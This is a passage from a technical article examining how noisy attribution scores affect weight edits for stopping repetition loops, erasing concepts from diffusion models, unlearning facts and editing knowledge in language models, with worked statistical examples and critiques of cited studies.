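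That result suggests that the gradient score may describe each loop fairly well, and that rankings differ between captures partly because the loops themselves differ. The evidence is indirect, since Zhang and colleagues used other models and short tasks such as completing a fact. If the result holds for loops, a shortlist from each capture would be more useful than one average across captures, as long as later tests cover many prompts.

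Different shortlists can also lead to equally good edits. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 neurons that could change small models' answers to two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He copied in the neurons' activations from a simpler question and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it too. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred its original answer, but in only 4 of the other 13.

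Once a model is deep in a loop, its next token is almost certain, as the probability of 0.99997 shows. But a weight edit affects every token, including those before the loop begins, when the leading candidates may be much closer in probability. Editing any of several small sets of neurons might then be enough to keep the model out of the loop.

Yavuz also found that zeroing a selected group of neurons can have a larger effect than zeroing random ones, even if the group carries no information about the question. In a test on capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random ones had almost no effect. Yet replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. An edit meant to stop loops could likewise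 outperform random edits by removing a signal that the model uses everywhere, so it also needs testing on prompts that do not cause loops.

The later test has to measure the outcome the edit is meant to change. Zeroing E2B's layer-10 neuron at the looping word changes that word's probability by less than 0.0001, so the neuron would have been ruled out by exact patching at that position. Lazaridis and colleagues explain that the neuron's small push towards the loop builds up over hundreds of tokens, which is visible only in a complete answer.

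Testing only the shortlist cannot find useful components that were ranked too low to be on it. Kramár and colleagues patched random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. For repetition loops, the equivalent would be to edit random groups of low-ranked neurons and generate complete answers. If some of those edits also stopped the loops, the shortlist would have missed useful neurons.

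## Removing concepts from image generators: scores across timesteps

At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the image and removes some of it. Over a typical run of 30 or 50 steps, the image goes from almost pure noise to a nearly finished picture, so a neuron that matters at step 3 may do little at step 40.

A weight edit acts at every timestep because the model uses the same weights throughout. To remove nudity or an artist's style with such an edit, a researcher has to combine the rankings from many timesteps, prompts and noise seeds into one list, and the method of combining them affects which components the list includes.

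### ConceptPrune

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, removed concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.5 by zeroing individual weights in its feed-forward layers. They call these weights "skilled neurons", although each is a single entry $W_{ij}$ in a weight matrix. The score is a version of Wanda, calculated separately at each timestep $t$:

$$S_{ij}(t) = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|h_j(t)\|,$$

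where $\|h_j(t)\|$ is the overall size of input $j$ across all the prompts and image positions.

They calculated the score for prompts that contain the concept, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", and for matching prompts without it, such as "a cat". A weight counts as skilled at a timestep if its score on the concept prompts is in the top $k$% of its row and is higher than its score on the matching prompts.

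Comparing the two sets of prompts is a weak test. The factor $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both scores, so it cancels, and the result depends only on whether input $j$ is larger when the prompt names the concept. Even a 0.1% difference counts, so for inputs that the concept hardly affects, other prompts or another seed could easily reverse the result.

Chavhan and colleagues ran 50 denoising steps and zeroed every weight that was skilled at any of the first 10 steps for styles and objects, the first 9 for nudity, or the first 20 for gender. In the conference version, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025) tried values of $k$ from 0.5% to 5% for each concept and kept the one that best balanced removing the concept with preserving others. On 4,703 test prompts, the original model generated nudity for 796 and the edited model for 47.

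They suggest that ten steps are usually enough because styles and objects form early. Another possible reason is that they reset the seed before every run, so the images with and without the concept start from identical noise and then drift apart. By the late steps, the images may also differ in layout and background, which would make the comparison less specific to the concept.

Resetting the seed makes the early comparison cleaner but hides variation between seeds, because repeating the procedure with the same prompts gives exactly the same weights. Pooling ten steps does not solve this, since all ten belong to runs that began from the same noise. Repeating the procedure with several seeds, while using the same seed within each pair of prompts, would keep the comparison clean and show how much the selection changes with the seed.

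### An unexplained setting

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, reran ConceptPrune to compare it with their own method. They had to choose a value for the "select ratio", which the original ConceptPrune paper does not explain, and they used 0.5. This setting selects only the weights that were skilled in more than a given share of the early steps. If 0.5 means half of the steps, the rule is a majority vote rather than a union.

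| Measure | Original paper | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the erased object still recognised | 1.8% | 13.3% |
| Images of other objects recognised | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| Successful attacks after erasing "church" | 22% | 76% |
| Successful attacks after erasing "parachute" | 34% | 92% |

Both papers appear to use the same attack, which searches for prompts that bring the erased object back. A majority vote can't select more weights than a union of the same timesteps, so the vote could explain why the rerun removed objects less completely. But the vote should also have reduced the harm to other objects, and the rerun harmed them more. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the model, since Nguyen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4.

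An invented example with six neurons and four timesteps shows how much the pooling rule can matter. At each timestep, the two highest-scoring neurons are selected.

| Neuron | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 5.5 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

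The rules give these selections:

- union over all steps: A, B, C, D and E
- union over steps 1 and 2: A, B and C
- selected in at least half of the steps: A, C and D
- two highest means over all steps: C and D
- two highest means over steps 1 and 2: A and B

The last two lists share no neurons, although every score is exact. Using more prompts or seeds would not make the lists more similar, because their disagreement comes from which timesteps count and how much.

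The union also gets larger when the ranking is unstable. If an irrelevant weight had an independent 2% chance of selection at each step, it would have an 18% chance ($1 - 0.98^{10}$) of entering a union over ten steps, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of being selected in at least five of them. Errors at neighbouring steps are surely correlated, so the union would grow more slowly than this. A majority vote, however, drops weights that matter a great deal at only one or two steps. This is a serious drawback for removal, which can fail if the edit misses a few components.

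Chavhan and colleagues report that skilled neurons make up less than 3% of the weights they considered. The paper defines this figure using the selection at a single timestep, so it doesn't measure how much the selections at different timesteps overlap. If the figure had described the union of those selections, it would have implied heavy overlap, because ten 2% selections with no overlap would cover 20% of the weights.

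### CAD-Erase

The method that Nguyen and colleagues proposed, CAD-Erase, averages over timesteps before it selects anything. It starts from the gap between the noise the model predicts with the concept $c$ in the prompt and with an empty prompt:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x_t,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\Phi(x_t, \varnothing, t) - \Phi(x_t, c, t)\big\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model's prediction, $x_t$ is an image with noise $\epsilon$ added to the level of timestep $t$, and the average covers images, timesteps and noise. The score of weight $w_i$ is

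$$a_i = w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i},$$

which estimates how much $J$ would fall if the weight were zero. The edit zeroes the weights with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% for objects and 0.075% for nudity.

Both predictions use the same noisy image, so the comparison stays matched at late timesteps, unlike in ConceptPrune. The score is also signed, so it can distinguish weights that help produce a concept from weights that suppress it. ConceptPrune's score cannot, because it contains only absolute sizes. When Nguyen and colleagues zeroed the weights that suppress "cassette player", the share of recognisable images rose from 7.2% to 27.6%.

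Nguyen and colleagues checked the approximation by zeroing small random sets of weights 1,000 times, and the predicted changes in $J$ correlated well with the real ones. This is an easier case than the edit itself, because a random set consists mostly of unimportant weights, while the edit removes the highest-scoring ones together, where a linear estimate is most likely to fail. $J$ also describes single predictions, but an image results from dozens that build on one another.

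The images give more direct evidence. After the edit, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8% of images on average. It recognised other objects in 71%, down from 78% before the edit. A second table in the paper appears to report the same edit, with nearly the same averages (1.6% and 70%). Results for individual objects were less consistent. French horns were still recognised in 4.4% of images in one table and 0.6% in the other. Drawing new noise and timesteps for the scoring could have caused this difference, but the paper doesn't explain it.

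### What changes from step to step

*Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (Yang, Cao and Xu, 2024) defines a neuron as one channel of a layer at one timestep, and scores it by how much its activation falls after fine-tuning erases a concept. Yang and colleagues called the five highest-scoring channels in each layer "concept neurons". They designed adversarial prompts to bring the concept back and measured how much these neurons' activations changed in response.

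Yang and colleagues measured this sensitivity at five of the 50 steps. Concept neurons were more sensitive than other neurons at each of them, and sensitivity tended to rise towards the end of the run. They suggest that it rises because the effect of the changed prompt accumulates. The rise could also reflect larger activations, since the measure is an absolute difference and grows with activation size. Activation size might also explain part of the difference between concept neurons and other neurons, because ranking channels by their change in activation favours channels with large activations.

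The figures are weak evidence on whether the ranking is stable, because a group of neurons can be more sensitive than the rest at every timestep even if its members change. Yang and colleagues also found that zeroing the top concept neuron in each layer made ordinary images worse, raising FID (a distance from real images, so lower is better) from 14.3 to 17.3. When they instead trained a mask to choose individual weights, FID was 13.6. That mask's loss averages over timesteps, as CAD-Erase does.

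*Not All Steps Matter* (Bandara, Kumari and Cheung, 2026) measures activity at every step of a 30-step run. Bandara and colleagues split the output matrix of each cross-attention head, which lets the prompt influence the image, into separate directions. A direction's score is how much activity along it changes when the prompt names the concept, averaged over six pairs of prompts. The scores of all directions at a step are combined into that step's "concept energy". The table shows how many steps it took to reach 50% and 90% of the total concept energy, averaged over 12 concepts per category.

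| Concepts | Stable Diffusion v1.4, half / 90% | SDXL, half / 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Content, such as nudity or gore | 4.2 / 13.6 | 5.2 / 14.9 |
| Objects | 6.3 / 18.1 | 7.2 / 19.6 |
| Styles | 8.7 / 22.4 | 9.9 / 23.2 |

The standard errors are about one step, so the contrast between content and styles is clear, but objects could be closer to either. If these proportions also hold for a 50-step run, half the energy comes by about step 7 for content and step 15 for styles. ConceptPrune's first ten steps would miss more than half of a style's activity. Its style edits still seemed to work, perhaps because many weights that are active early remain active later. But Chavhan and colleagues counted an edit as successful whenever the edited image matched the prompt less well than the original did, so general damage to the image would also count as success.

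Falling energy does not by itself change a ranking. If every score halved from one step to the next, the order would stay the same, but the gaps between components would shrink. A G-study would count that as a component-by-timestep interaction, which lowers both $E\rho^2$ and $\Phi$. Bandara and colleagues also found that fewer directions scored at least a tenth of each step's highest score as the run went on, but this can happen without a change in order. For example, if scores of 10, 4 and 2 fell to 5, 1 and 0.3, the number of directions that pass would drop from three to two, while the order stayed the same. Rank correlations between steps, or the overlap of the top directions, would show whether the order changed.

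The paper's most useful experiment suppresses the same set of directions during only part of the run. It uses adversarial prompts that made the original model produce nudity 69.8% of the time.

| Steps with suppression | Nudity | Reduction per step, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 37.9% | 6.4 |
| 5–10 | 57.6% | 2.4 |
| 10–20 | 63.2% | 0.7 |
| 20–30 | 67.4% | 0.2 |
| all | 18.5% | 1.7 |

The reductions from the four windows add up to 52.9 points, close to the 51.2 points from suppressing throughout. A simple mean over timesteps is therefore hard to justify for nudity, even if it is perfectly reliable. It weights early and late steps equally, but intervening at a late step has about a thirtieth of the effect of intervening at an early one.

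One could instead weight the timesteps by these reductions. The four windows account for 60%, 23%, 12% and 4% of the combined effect. If the four steps in the invented example stood for these windows, the weighted means would be 7.4 for neuron A, 5.6 for B, 5.0 for C and 1.7 for D, so the selection would change from C and D to A and B. A style would need flatter weights because its energy lasts longer.

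Bandara and colleagues used their measurements to vary the suppression across timesteps. They derived the schedule by minimising the damage to other content for a given amount of removal. If the possible damage is about the same at every step, the best strength at each step is proportional to the concept's energy there. They also limit suppression at each step to the directions active at that step. Nudity fell to 10.9%, compared with 18.5% for uniform suppression, and images for ordinary prompts matched their captions better.

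The lower nudity rate is surprising, because the adaptive method never suppresses more than the uniform one at any step. Avoiding unnecessary suppression could explain better images, but not more complete removal. The adaptive method may remove more nudity because some of the directions it leaves alone reduce nudity, like the negative weights that Nguyen and colleagues found. Bandara and colleagues score directions by absolute size, so uniform suppression could remove these too.

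Such a schedule has to change the model's computation at each step, so one fixed set of weights can't implement it. Anyone who has the model file can also switch the schedule off. For an openly released model, a weight edit must still use one selection of components for all steps.

### Which conditions the studies varied

| Study | Prompts | Noise | Timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chavhan and colleagues | several pairs, combined | one fixed seed | first 9 to 20 of 50, combined |
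| Nguyen and colleagues | one concept prompt against an empty one | averaged | averaged |
| Yang and colleagues | 39 to 104 pairs, averaged | no separate result | 5 of 50, separate results |
| Bandara and colleagues | 6 pairs per concept, averaged | no separate result | all 30, separate results |

None of these studies appears to compare the components selected with different seeds, or to report how much the selections at different timesteps overlap. An average over noise should be more reliable than a score from one seed, but we can't tell how much more without results for each seed. The data for a G-study would be easy to collect because ConceptPrune already calculates a score for every weight at each step. Running it with four seeds and keeping the scores for each prompt would give a fully crossed design.

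In the invented G-study earlier, spreading scores over more timesteps helped more than adding prompts, but that study treated timesteps as interchangeable. The suppression experiment shows that they are not, at least for nudity. If the model always runs the same 30 steps, it is better to treat them as fixed, weight them by their effect on the image, and treat prompts and seeds as random. If a user changes the number of steps, the model runs at noise levels that the scores may not have covered.

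### Concepts that survive erasure

A stable selection can still miss part of a concept if all the calibration prompts name it with the same word. For the object "church", Chavhan and colleagues used prompts of the form "a church near a road", changing only the place. More such prompts would average out the effect of the place, but they could not show whether generating a cathedral depends on other weights.

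Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested this kind of failure with 5,056 prompts. The prompts combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". After erasing an object with one of six methods, they checked whether the model still produced it in these combinations, whether it could still produce other things, and whether attributes moved to the wrong object.

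Erasure was incomplete and did considerable damage to other concepts. The models still produced the erased object in 23% to 35% of images, depending on the method and the judge, down from about 92%. Recognition of the concepts meant to survive fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, with more damage to concepts closer in meaning to the erased one.

Erasing a broad category hardly affected its members. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of images. In seven of the eleven categories, the rate stayed above 80% for all six methods. Attributes also appeared on the wrong object more often after erasure. According to one of the judges, this happened in about 35% of images before erasure and 52% to 61% afterwards, for prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant".

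Saha and colleagues did not test ConceptPrune or CAD-Erase. The methods they tested do not choose components by attribution scores, so unstable rankings of components cannot explain the failures. Several of these methods mainly change how the model responds to particular words, so it is not surprising that erasing "vehicle" leaves "car" intact. But the results show that testing only the erased word can miss most of what remains of the concept.

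Editing the selected weights can also affect related concepts. Chavhan and colleagues noticed that removing "English springer" also removed a few related dog breeds, and Nguyen and colleagues saw similar interference between Rembrandt and Caravaggio. For attribution-based erasure, one could calibrate separately on the broad term, its subclasses and descriptions with attributes, then compare the selected weights. Editing the union of these weights might remove more of the concept, but it would probably harm more related concepts too.

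Saha and colleagues found that erasing an object's variants one at a time worked better than erasing them all at once. If this also holds for edits guided by attribution scores, rescoring the components after each edit may help, since the remaining variants may depend on weights that ranked low in the original model.

### Do a few neurons hold a memorized image?

Image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, which can violate privacy or copyright. *Finding NeMo* (2024) describes a method for finding the neurons responsible. It selects cross-attention neurons with unusually high activations on the picture's original prompt, then tests each one's influence on the copying. Switching off a small number often stopped the model from producing an exact copy. When the model had memorized only a template, such as a background, this usually took more neurons. For some prompts,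 the memorization was spread over many neurons in several layers, and even switching off a substantial number did not stop it.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, dispute that models store memorized images locally at all. They tested NeMo and a Wanda-based method much like ConceptPrune. With both, they found that pruning the selected components stops the original prompt from producing the image, but the model can still reproduce it from other inputs, so pruning hid the image without removing it.

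They also report that different inputs leading to the same image produce different activations, and that the weights identified as responsible vary across inputs and methods. The disagreement between methods is weak evidence, because NeMo searches cross-attention layers and the Wanda-based method searches feed-forward layers. The disagreement between inputs is stronger evidence, because the image stays the same and only the input changes.

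Both pruning methods chose components using one prompt per image, so they treated the prompt as a fixed facet when it should have been random. Repeating the scoring with the same prompt and new seeds could give very high reliability without showing whether the scores hold for other inputs. For a memorized image, the universe of acceptable conditions has to include every input that can produce it.

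The results don't fully establish that the memory is spread throughout the network. Many inputs could reach the same stored memory by separate routes, and pruning might have cut only the route from the original prompt. Either way, selecting components using one prompt is not enough. Kowalczuk and colleagues removed the images more reliably by fine-tuning the whole model against a changing set of inputs, which doesn't require choosing components.

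The evidence comes mainly from Stable Diffusion v1.4, the only model with a large public list of memorized prompts. Kowalczuk and colleagues also caution that removing one picture is different from removing a concept such as nudity, which covers countless images. Their result therefore doesn't show that every concept edit leaves its target recoverable. But the high attack rates in the rerun of ConceptPrune suggest that concept edits can leave their targets recoverable too.

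## How selection error becomes edit failure

The image generators that Kowalczuk and colleagues pruned could still reproduce the memorized pictures. One possible reason for such a failure is an incomplete list of components. A simple model gives the number of components a ranking misses at each level of reliability and helps explain why some edits work despite these omissions.

### What a noisy ranking selects

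Take the classical model $X = T + E$ again, but let $T$ be the true effect of editing a component. Suppose that $T$ and the noise $E$ are both normal with mean zero. The best estimate of the true effect of a component with score $x$ is then

$$E[T \mid X = x] = Rx,$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the score.

The selector takes the top fraction $p$. In a normal distribution, the average of that fraction lies $i = \varphi(z)/p$ standard deviations above the mean, where $z$ is the cut and $\varphi$ the normal density. This number is the selection intensity. For the top 1%, $z = 2.33$ and $i = 0.02665/0.01 = 2.67$. The selected components have an average score of $i\sigma_X$, and since $\sigma_X = \sigma_T/\sqrt{R}$, their average true effect is

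$$R \cdot i\,\sigma_X = i\sqrt{R}\;\sigma_T.$$

The table gives this average in standard deviations of true effect. It also gives the share of the true top 1% that the selector recovers and the share of components that two independent repetitions would both select.

| Reliability | Average true effect | True top 1% recovered | Shared by two repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 13% | 4% |
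| 0.50 | 1.88 | 27% | 13% |
| 0.80 | 2.38 | 53% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 2.53 | 67% | 54% |
| 1.00 | 2.67 | 100% | 100% |

With a reliability of 0.80, nearly half of the selected components are outside the true top 1%, yet the average true effect of the selection is 89% of the highest possible. Most of the wrongly selected components fall just short of the top 1%, and their true effects average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Selection error therefore does little harm to an edit that depends on a large total effect, but a lot to one that depends on particular components. Recovering 90% of the true top 1% would take a reliability of about 0.99.

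If the effects of components add up, selecting more components can make up for a poor ranking. To match the total effect of the top 1% from a perfect ranking, an edit has to include the top 1.14% when the scores have a reliability of 0.80, and the top 2.24% when they have a reliability of 0.25. A larger edit has more chances to damage something else.

### Why the scores shrink on new prompts

Components reach the top of a list partly because of errors that raise their scores, so their scores fall towards the mean when someone scores them again on an independent batch. In the model, the selected components' average falls to $R$ times its first value. It drops from 5.33 to 1.33 standard deviations of true effect at a reliability of 0.25, and from 2.98 to 2.38 at 0.80.

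Adding up the selected scores therefore overestimates an edit's effect. Dividing the selected components' average score in the second batch by their average in the first measures this shrinkage and gives a rough estimate of reliability. Both averages must be relative to the mean of all components in the same batch, and the estimate reflects reliability only across the conditions that changed between the batches.

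Noise also limits how well a score can correlate with an edit's measured effect. The observed correlation is at most $\sqrt{R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{effect}}}$ by the formula given earlier, because unrelated noise increases both standard deviations without changing the covariance. With a score reliability of 0.25 and an effect reliability of 0.64, the maximum correlation is $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.40$.

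Testing only the selected components further lowers the correlation between scores and effects, because the scores of those components vary little. With perfectly measured effects and a reliability of 0.80, the correlation is 0.89 over all components but 0.53 within the top 1%. At a reliability of 0.25, it falls from 0.50 to 0.18. A fair test of a score must therefore include edits to some low-ranked components.

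### The same reliability with heavy tails

Real attribution scores often have a few extreme values, and then the table can be badly wrong in either direction. Here are three invented models that all have a reliability of 0.25:

| True effects | Noise | True top 1% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 13% |
| 10 for 1% of components, 0 for the rest | normal | 98% |
| normal | 17.4 for a random 1% of components, 0 for the rest | 1% |

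In the second model, as in the earlier example with a clear gap at the cut, noise rarely hides the important components. In the third, spurious scores fill the whole list, and the selector does no better than chance. Regression to the mean barely shrinks the selected scores in the second model but shrinks them almost to zero in the third.

A histogram of scores from one batch can't distinguish these two cases, because both have a small group of components far above the rest. If one strange prompt produced the extreme scores, a second batch will have different components at the top. Averaging over more prompts helps, and so does a trimmed mean, although trimming also discards components that do matter, but only for a few prompts.

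### Three kinds of failure

An edit that misses important components can leave the unwanted behaviour in place. This is hard to notice if the test uses the same kind of prompts as the scoring, because the missed components may be the ones that matter for other prompts.

An edit that includes the wrong components can damage other abilities. The model above does not predict this damage, since a component's effect on refusal need not be related to its effect on arithmetic. Even an edit to exactly the right components can cause harm if the language model also uses them for other purposes. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models using the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms. With each algorithm, the models that kept different knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

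The third failure comes from a consistent bias, which makes the selector pick the wrong set every time. The formula for the average true effect must then use the correlation between score and true effect in place of $\sqrt{R}$. In the earlier example of a biased score, reliability was 0.99 but the correlation was only 0.1. A selector using that score would recover about 2% of the true top 1%, and the components it picked would have an average true effect of 0.27 standard deviations. Eswar and colleagues warn that a bad selector can pass the usual checks of perplexity, rank correlation and calibration accuracy.

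Retraining can introduce its own bias, because the scores describe the model before the edit and training may change which components matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods are better at predicting which components will matter after an update, though they identify only some of them.

### Removing a behaviour and installing one

Suppose that any of ten components can produce an unwanted behaviour by itself. Removing the behaviour then requires finding all ten, so a selector that finds each one independently with probability $q$ succeeds with probability $q^{10}$. If editing any one of ten components is enough to install a wanted behaviour, the same selector succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^{10}$.

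| Chance of finding each component | Removal, all ten needed | Installation, any one enough | Installation, any of ten groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | practically 0 | 75% | 2% |
| 53% | 0.2% | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 99% | 90% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The first two rows use the recovery rates for reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.80. Removal fails at both. Installation tolerates selection errors far better, but less so if several components have to work together, as the last column shows. Real selections aren't independent, because a score that misses one component may miss similar ones for the same reason.

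The refusal edits fit the installation side of this argument, since two nearly disjoint sets of weight rows each installed refusal. The loop edits seem to contradict the removal side, because Lazaridis and colleagues removed most loops with rankings that changed from one capture to the next. But a loop has to continue for hundreds of tokens, so disturbing it anywhere may be enough to break it. Removal depends on whether the unedited components can still produce the behaviour. Disabling one stage is enough if every route to the behaviour passes through it, but if there are several separate routes, the edit has to block all of them.

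Removal is also harder if it has to last. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew where some facts were stored. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of six groups of invented people, and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used unlearning methods to try to remove the details of three groups.

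An AUROC measured whether each method changed the right weights, based on how well its weight changes separated the storage area from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best ordinary method, scored 0.515, while an oracle that was allowed to change only the right weights scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle.

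The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times for each of 100 forgotten people. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. The oracle also used a different training objective, so knowing where the details were stored may not explain its whole advantage. Giving SimNPO the same storage map would separate the effect of location from that of the objective. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the map a method could miss and still work, because the oracle had all of it.

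*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in ordinary models. The researchers located parameter vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them during inference. Directly deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

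Finding the components that matter for the output may not be enough to remove a fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts, including which sport an athlete plays, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared selections containing equal numbers of parameters. Some came from causal tracing and attribution patching, which measure effects on the output. Another consisted of the MLP layers that seem to look up the fact. For athletes, they found these layers by training probes to read the sport from each layer and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rises quickly.

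Edits to the lookup layers held up better when Guo and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions, or retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested the other half. Edits guided by output effects often did no better than updating the whole model. The likely reason is that output scores, even reliable ones, are consistently biased towards components that extract and format the answer. Editing those components would leave the fact itself in the model, where another question could still reach it.

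Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, concluding from controlled experiments that identifying and modifying particular parameters does not reliably remove knowledge. This is compatible with the LACUNA result if the true location helps but current methods rarely find it. Knowledge in an ordinary model may also have no compact location, since the storage areas in LACUNA exist only because training created them.

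### Edits that work in the wrong place

All of this assumes that the selected location matters, but it sometimes makes surprisingly little difference. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing finds the best layer for rewriting a fact. Causal tracing first adds noise to the subject of a sentence. In one example, the model GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, which fell to 0.001 with the noise. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

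$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Their main editing method, ROME, changes one MLP matrix to make the model output a false statement, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

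If tracing found the right place to edit, edit success should be higher for facts with a larger tracing effect at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Noise can't easily explain this, because it would not reverse the sign, and reducing a true correlation of 0.5 to a magnitude of 0.13 would require the product of the two measures' reliabilities to be about 0.07.

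In a regression over nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. The 94.7% overstates how much the choice of layer mattered. Average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that one layer. With so many nearly perfect edits, there was also little variation left for the tracing effect to explain.

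Hase and colleagues partly answered this objection by testing four other editing goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. On average, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance, which left much more to predict, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when the edit had to restore the right answer on a noised sentence, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

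They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model accumulates at others. That fits the argument about installation, since writing a new fact at any of many layers would be sufficient. The erasure result fits the argument about removal less well, because tracing was hardly more useful there. But erasing a fact meant lowering the probability of its answer, and *LACUNA* shows that a method can do this without changing the weights that store the fact.

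In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether selected attention heads still have an advantage when the edit is as good as possible. They wanted to make Alpaca-7B more truthful, so they selected the 16 of its 1,024 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. They compared these with 16 random sets of 16 heads.

They first added to each head's output a fixed direction based on the average difference between true and false answers. This simple edit worked much better on the selected heads than on random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), where it often had no noticeable effect. Then they used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these trained edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but the random sets were often just as good.

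The first comparison looked convincing because the score and the simple edit used the same activations. If a head's activations poorly separate true answers from false ones, they also give a poor direction to add, even if a better edit at that head would work. The selected heads therefore did better partly because of the edit used to compare them.

Wang and Veitch also trained edits on 24 random single heads. Five of them matched the best results, and none of the five had a high probing score. Several single heads were therefore sufficient, but most were not. If 5 in 24 is typical, a random set of 16 heads has a 98% chance of containing at least one sufficient head, since $1 - (19/24)^{16} = 0.98$. That could explain why the random sets did so well. With only 24 heads sampled, though, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 42%.

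The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank fixed answers, so the choice of heads may still affect some measures of truthfulness. The experiment also covers only one model and one behaviour, and making a model answer truthfully is a different task from making it unable to produce harmful answers.

### Edits that depend on the ranking

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports both stable rankings and better edits. Its method is meant to make edited facts carry over to questions that combine several facts. For example, if a model learns that an athlete plays another sport, it should also change its answer about the country where the athlete's sport began. The method scores the layers that store the relevant facts and the earlier layers that activate them, then edits the highest-scoring layers of both kinds.

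Researchers ranked GPT-J's layers for eight kinds of fact using prompts with no examples, one example or several. The top nine layers were the same each time, with a few changes in order. This is encouraging, but picking nine of 28 layers is easier than picking 1% of a model's neurons. The test also varied only the number of examples in the prompt. A second check repeated the scoring over several sampling runs and got almost identical scores, but this gives little evidence about other prompts.

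The printed rankings also contain apparent errors. For facts about languages and sports teams, the attention and feed-forward rankings list the same nine layers in the same order. One attention list includes layer 6 twice. The paper places GPT-J's activating layers at 16 to 18 in one passage and at 3 to 8 in another. The first passage also puts some fact-storing layers beyond the model's last layer. These problems make the stability result hard to rely on.

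ACE answered 46.5% of the combined questions correctly on GPT-J and 58.2% on Qwen3-8B. PMET, the editing method ACE builds on, reached 38.3% and 21.1% when it edited the same number of layers. The number of layers therefore doesn't explain the gain. ACE's two-stage procedure may have contributed, as well as its choice of layers.

Leaving out the two highest-ranked fact-storing layers reduced accuracy by 27% on GPT-J and 40% on Qwen3-8B, relative to the full edit. Skipping two lower-ranked layers instead would show how much of this loss comes from the rank of the omitted layers and how much from making a smaller edit. The paper does include a random comparison for deletion, where zeroing the top 1% of neurons for a kind of fact reduced accuracy by more than 90%, while zeroing a random 1% reduced it by 8% to 9%.

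The best evidence that a ranking can guide edits comes from *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024). Its method, COAR, zeroes a random 5% or 10% of a model's components, records the change in the model's output, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. A linear regression then estimates how much each component contributes. The scores therefore come from removing many components together, as an edit does.

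For an image classifier with 22,720 filters, the scores' predictions correlated at 0.65 with the real effects of removing new random sets of filters. Scores from zeroing one filter at a time reached only 0.34. Filters interact, so even exact measurements of their individual effects poorly predict the effect of removing them together. Noise can't explain the lower correlation, since zeroing the same filter on the same image always gives the same result.

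To choose components for an edit, Shah and colleagues compared their scores on target examples with those on other examples:

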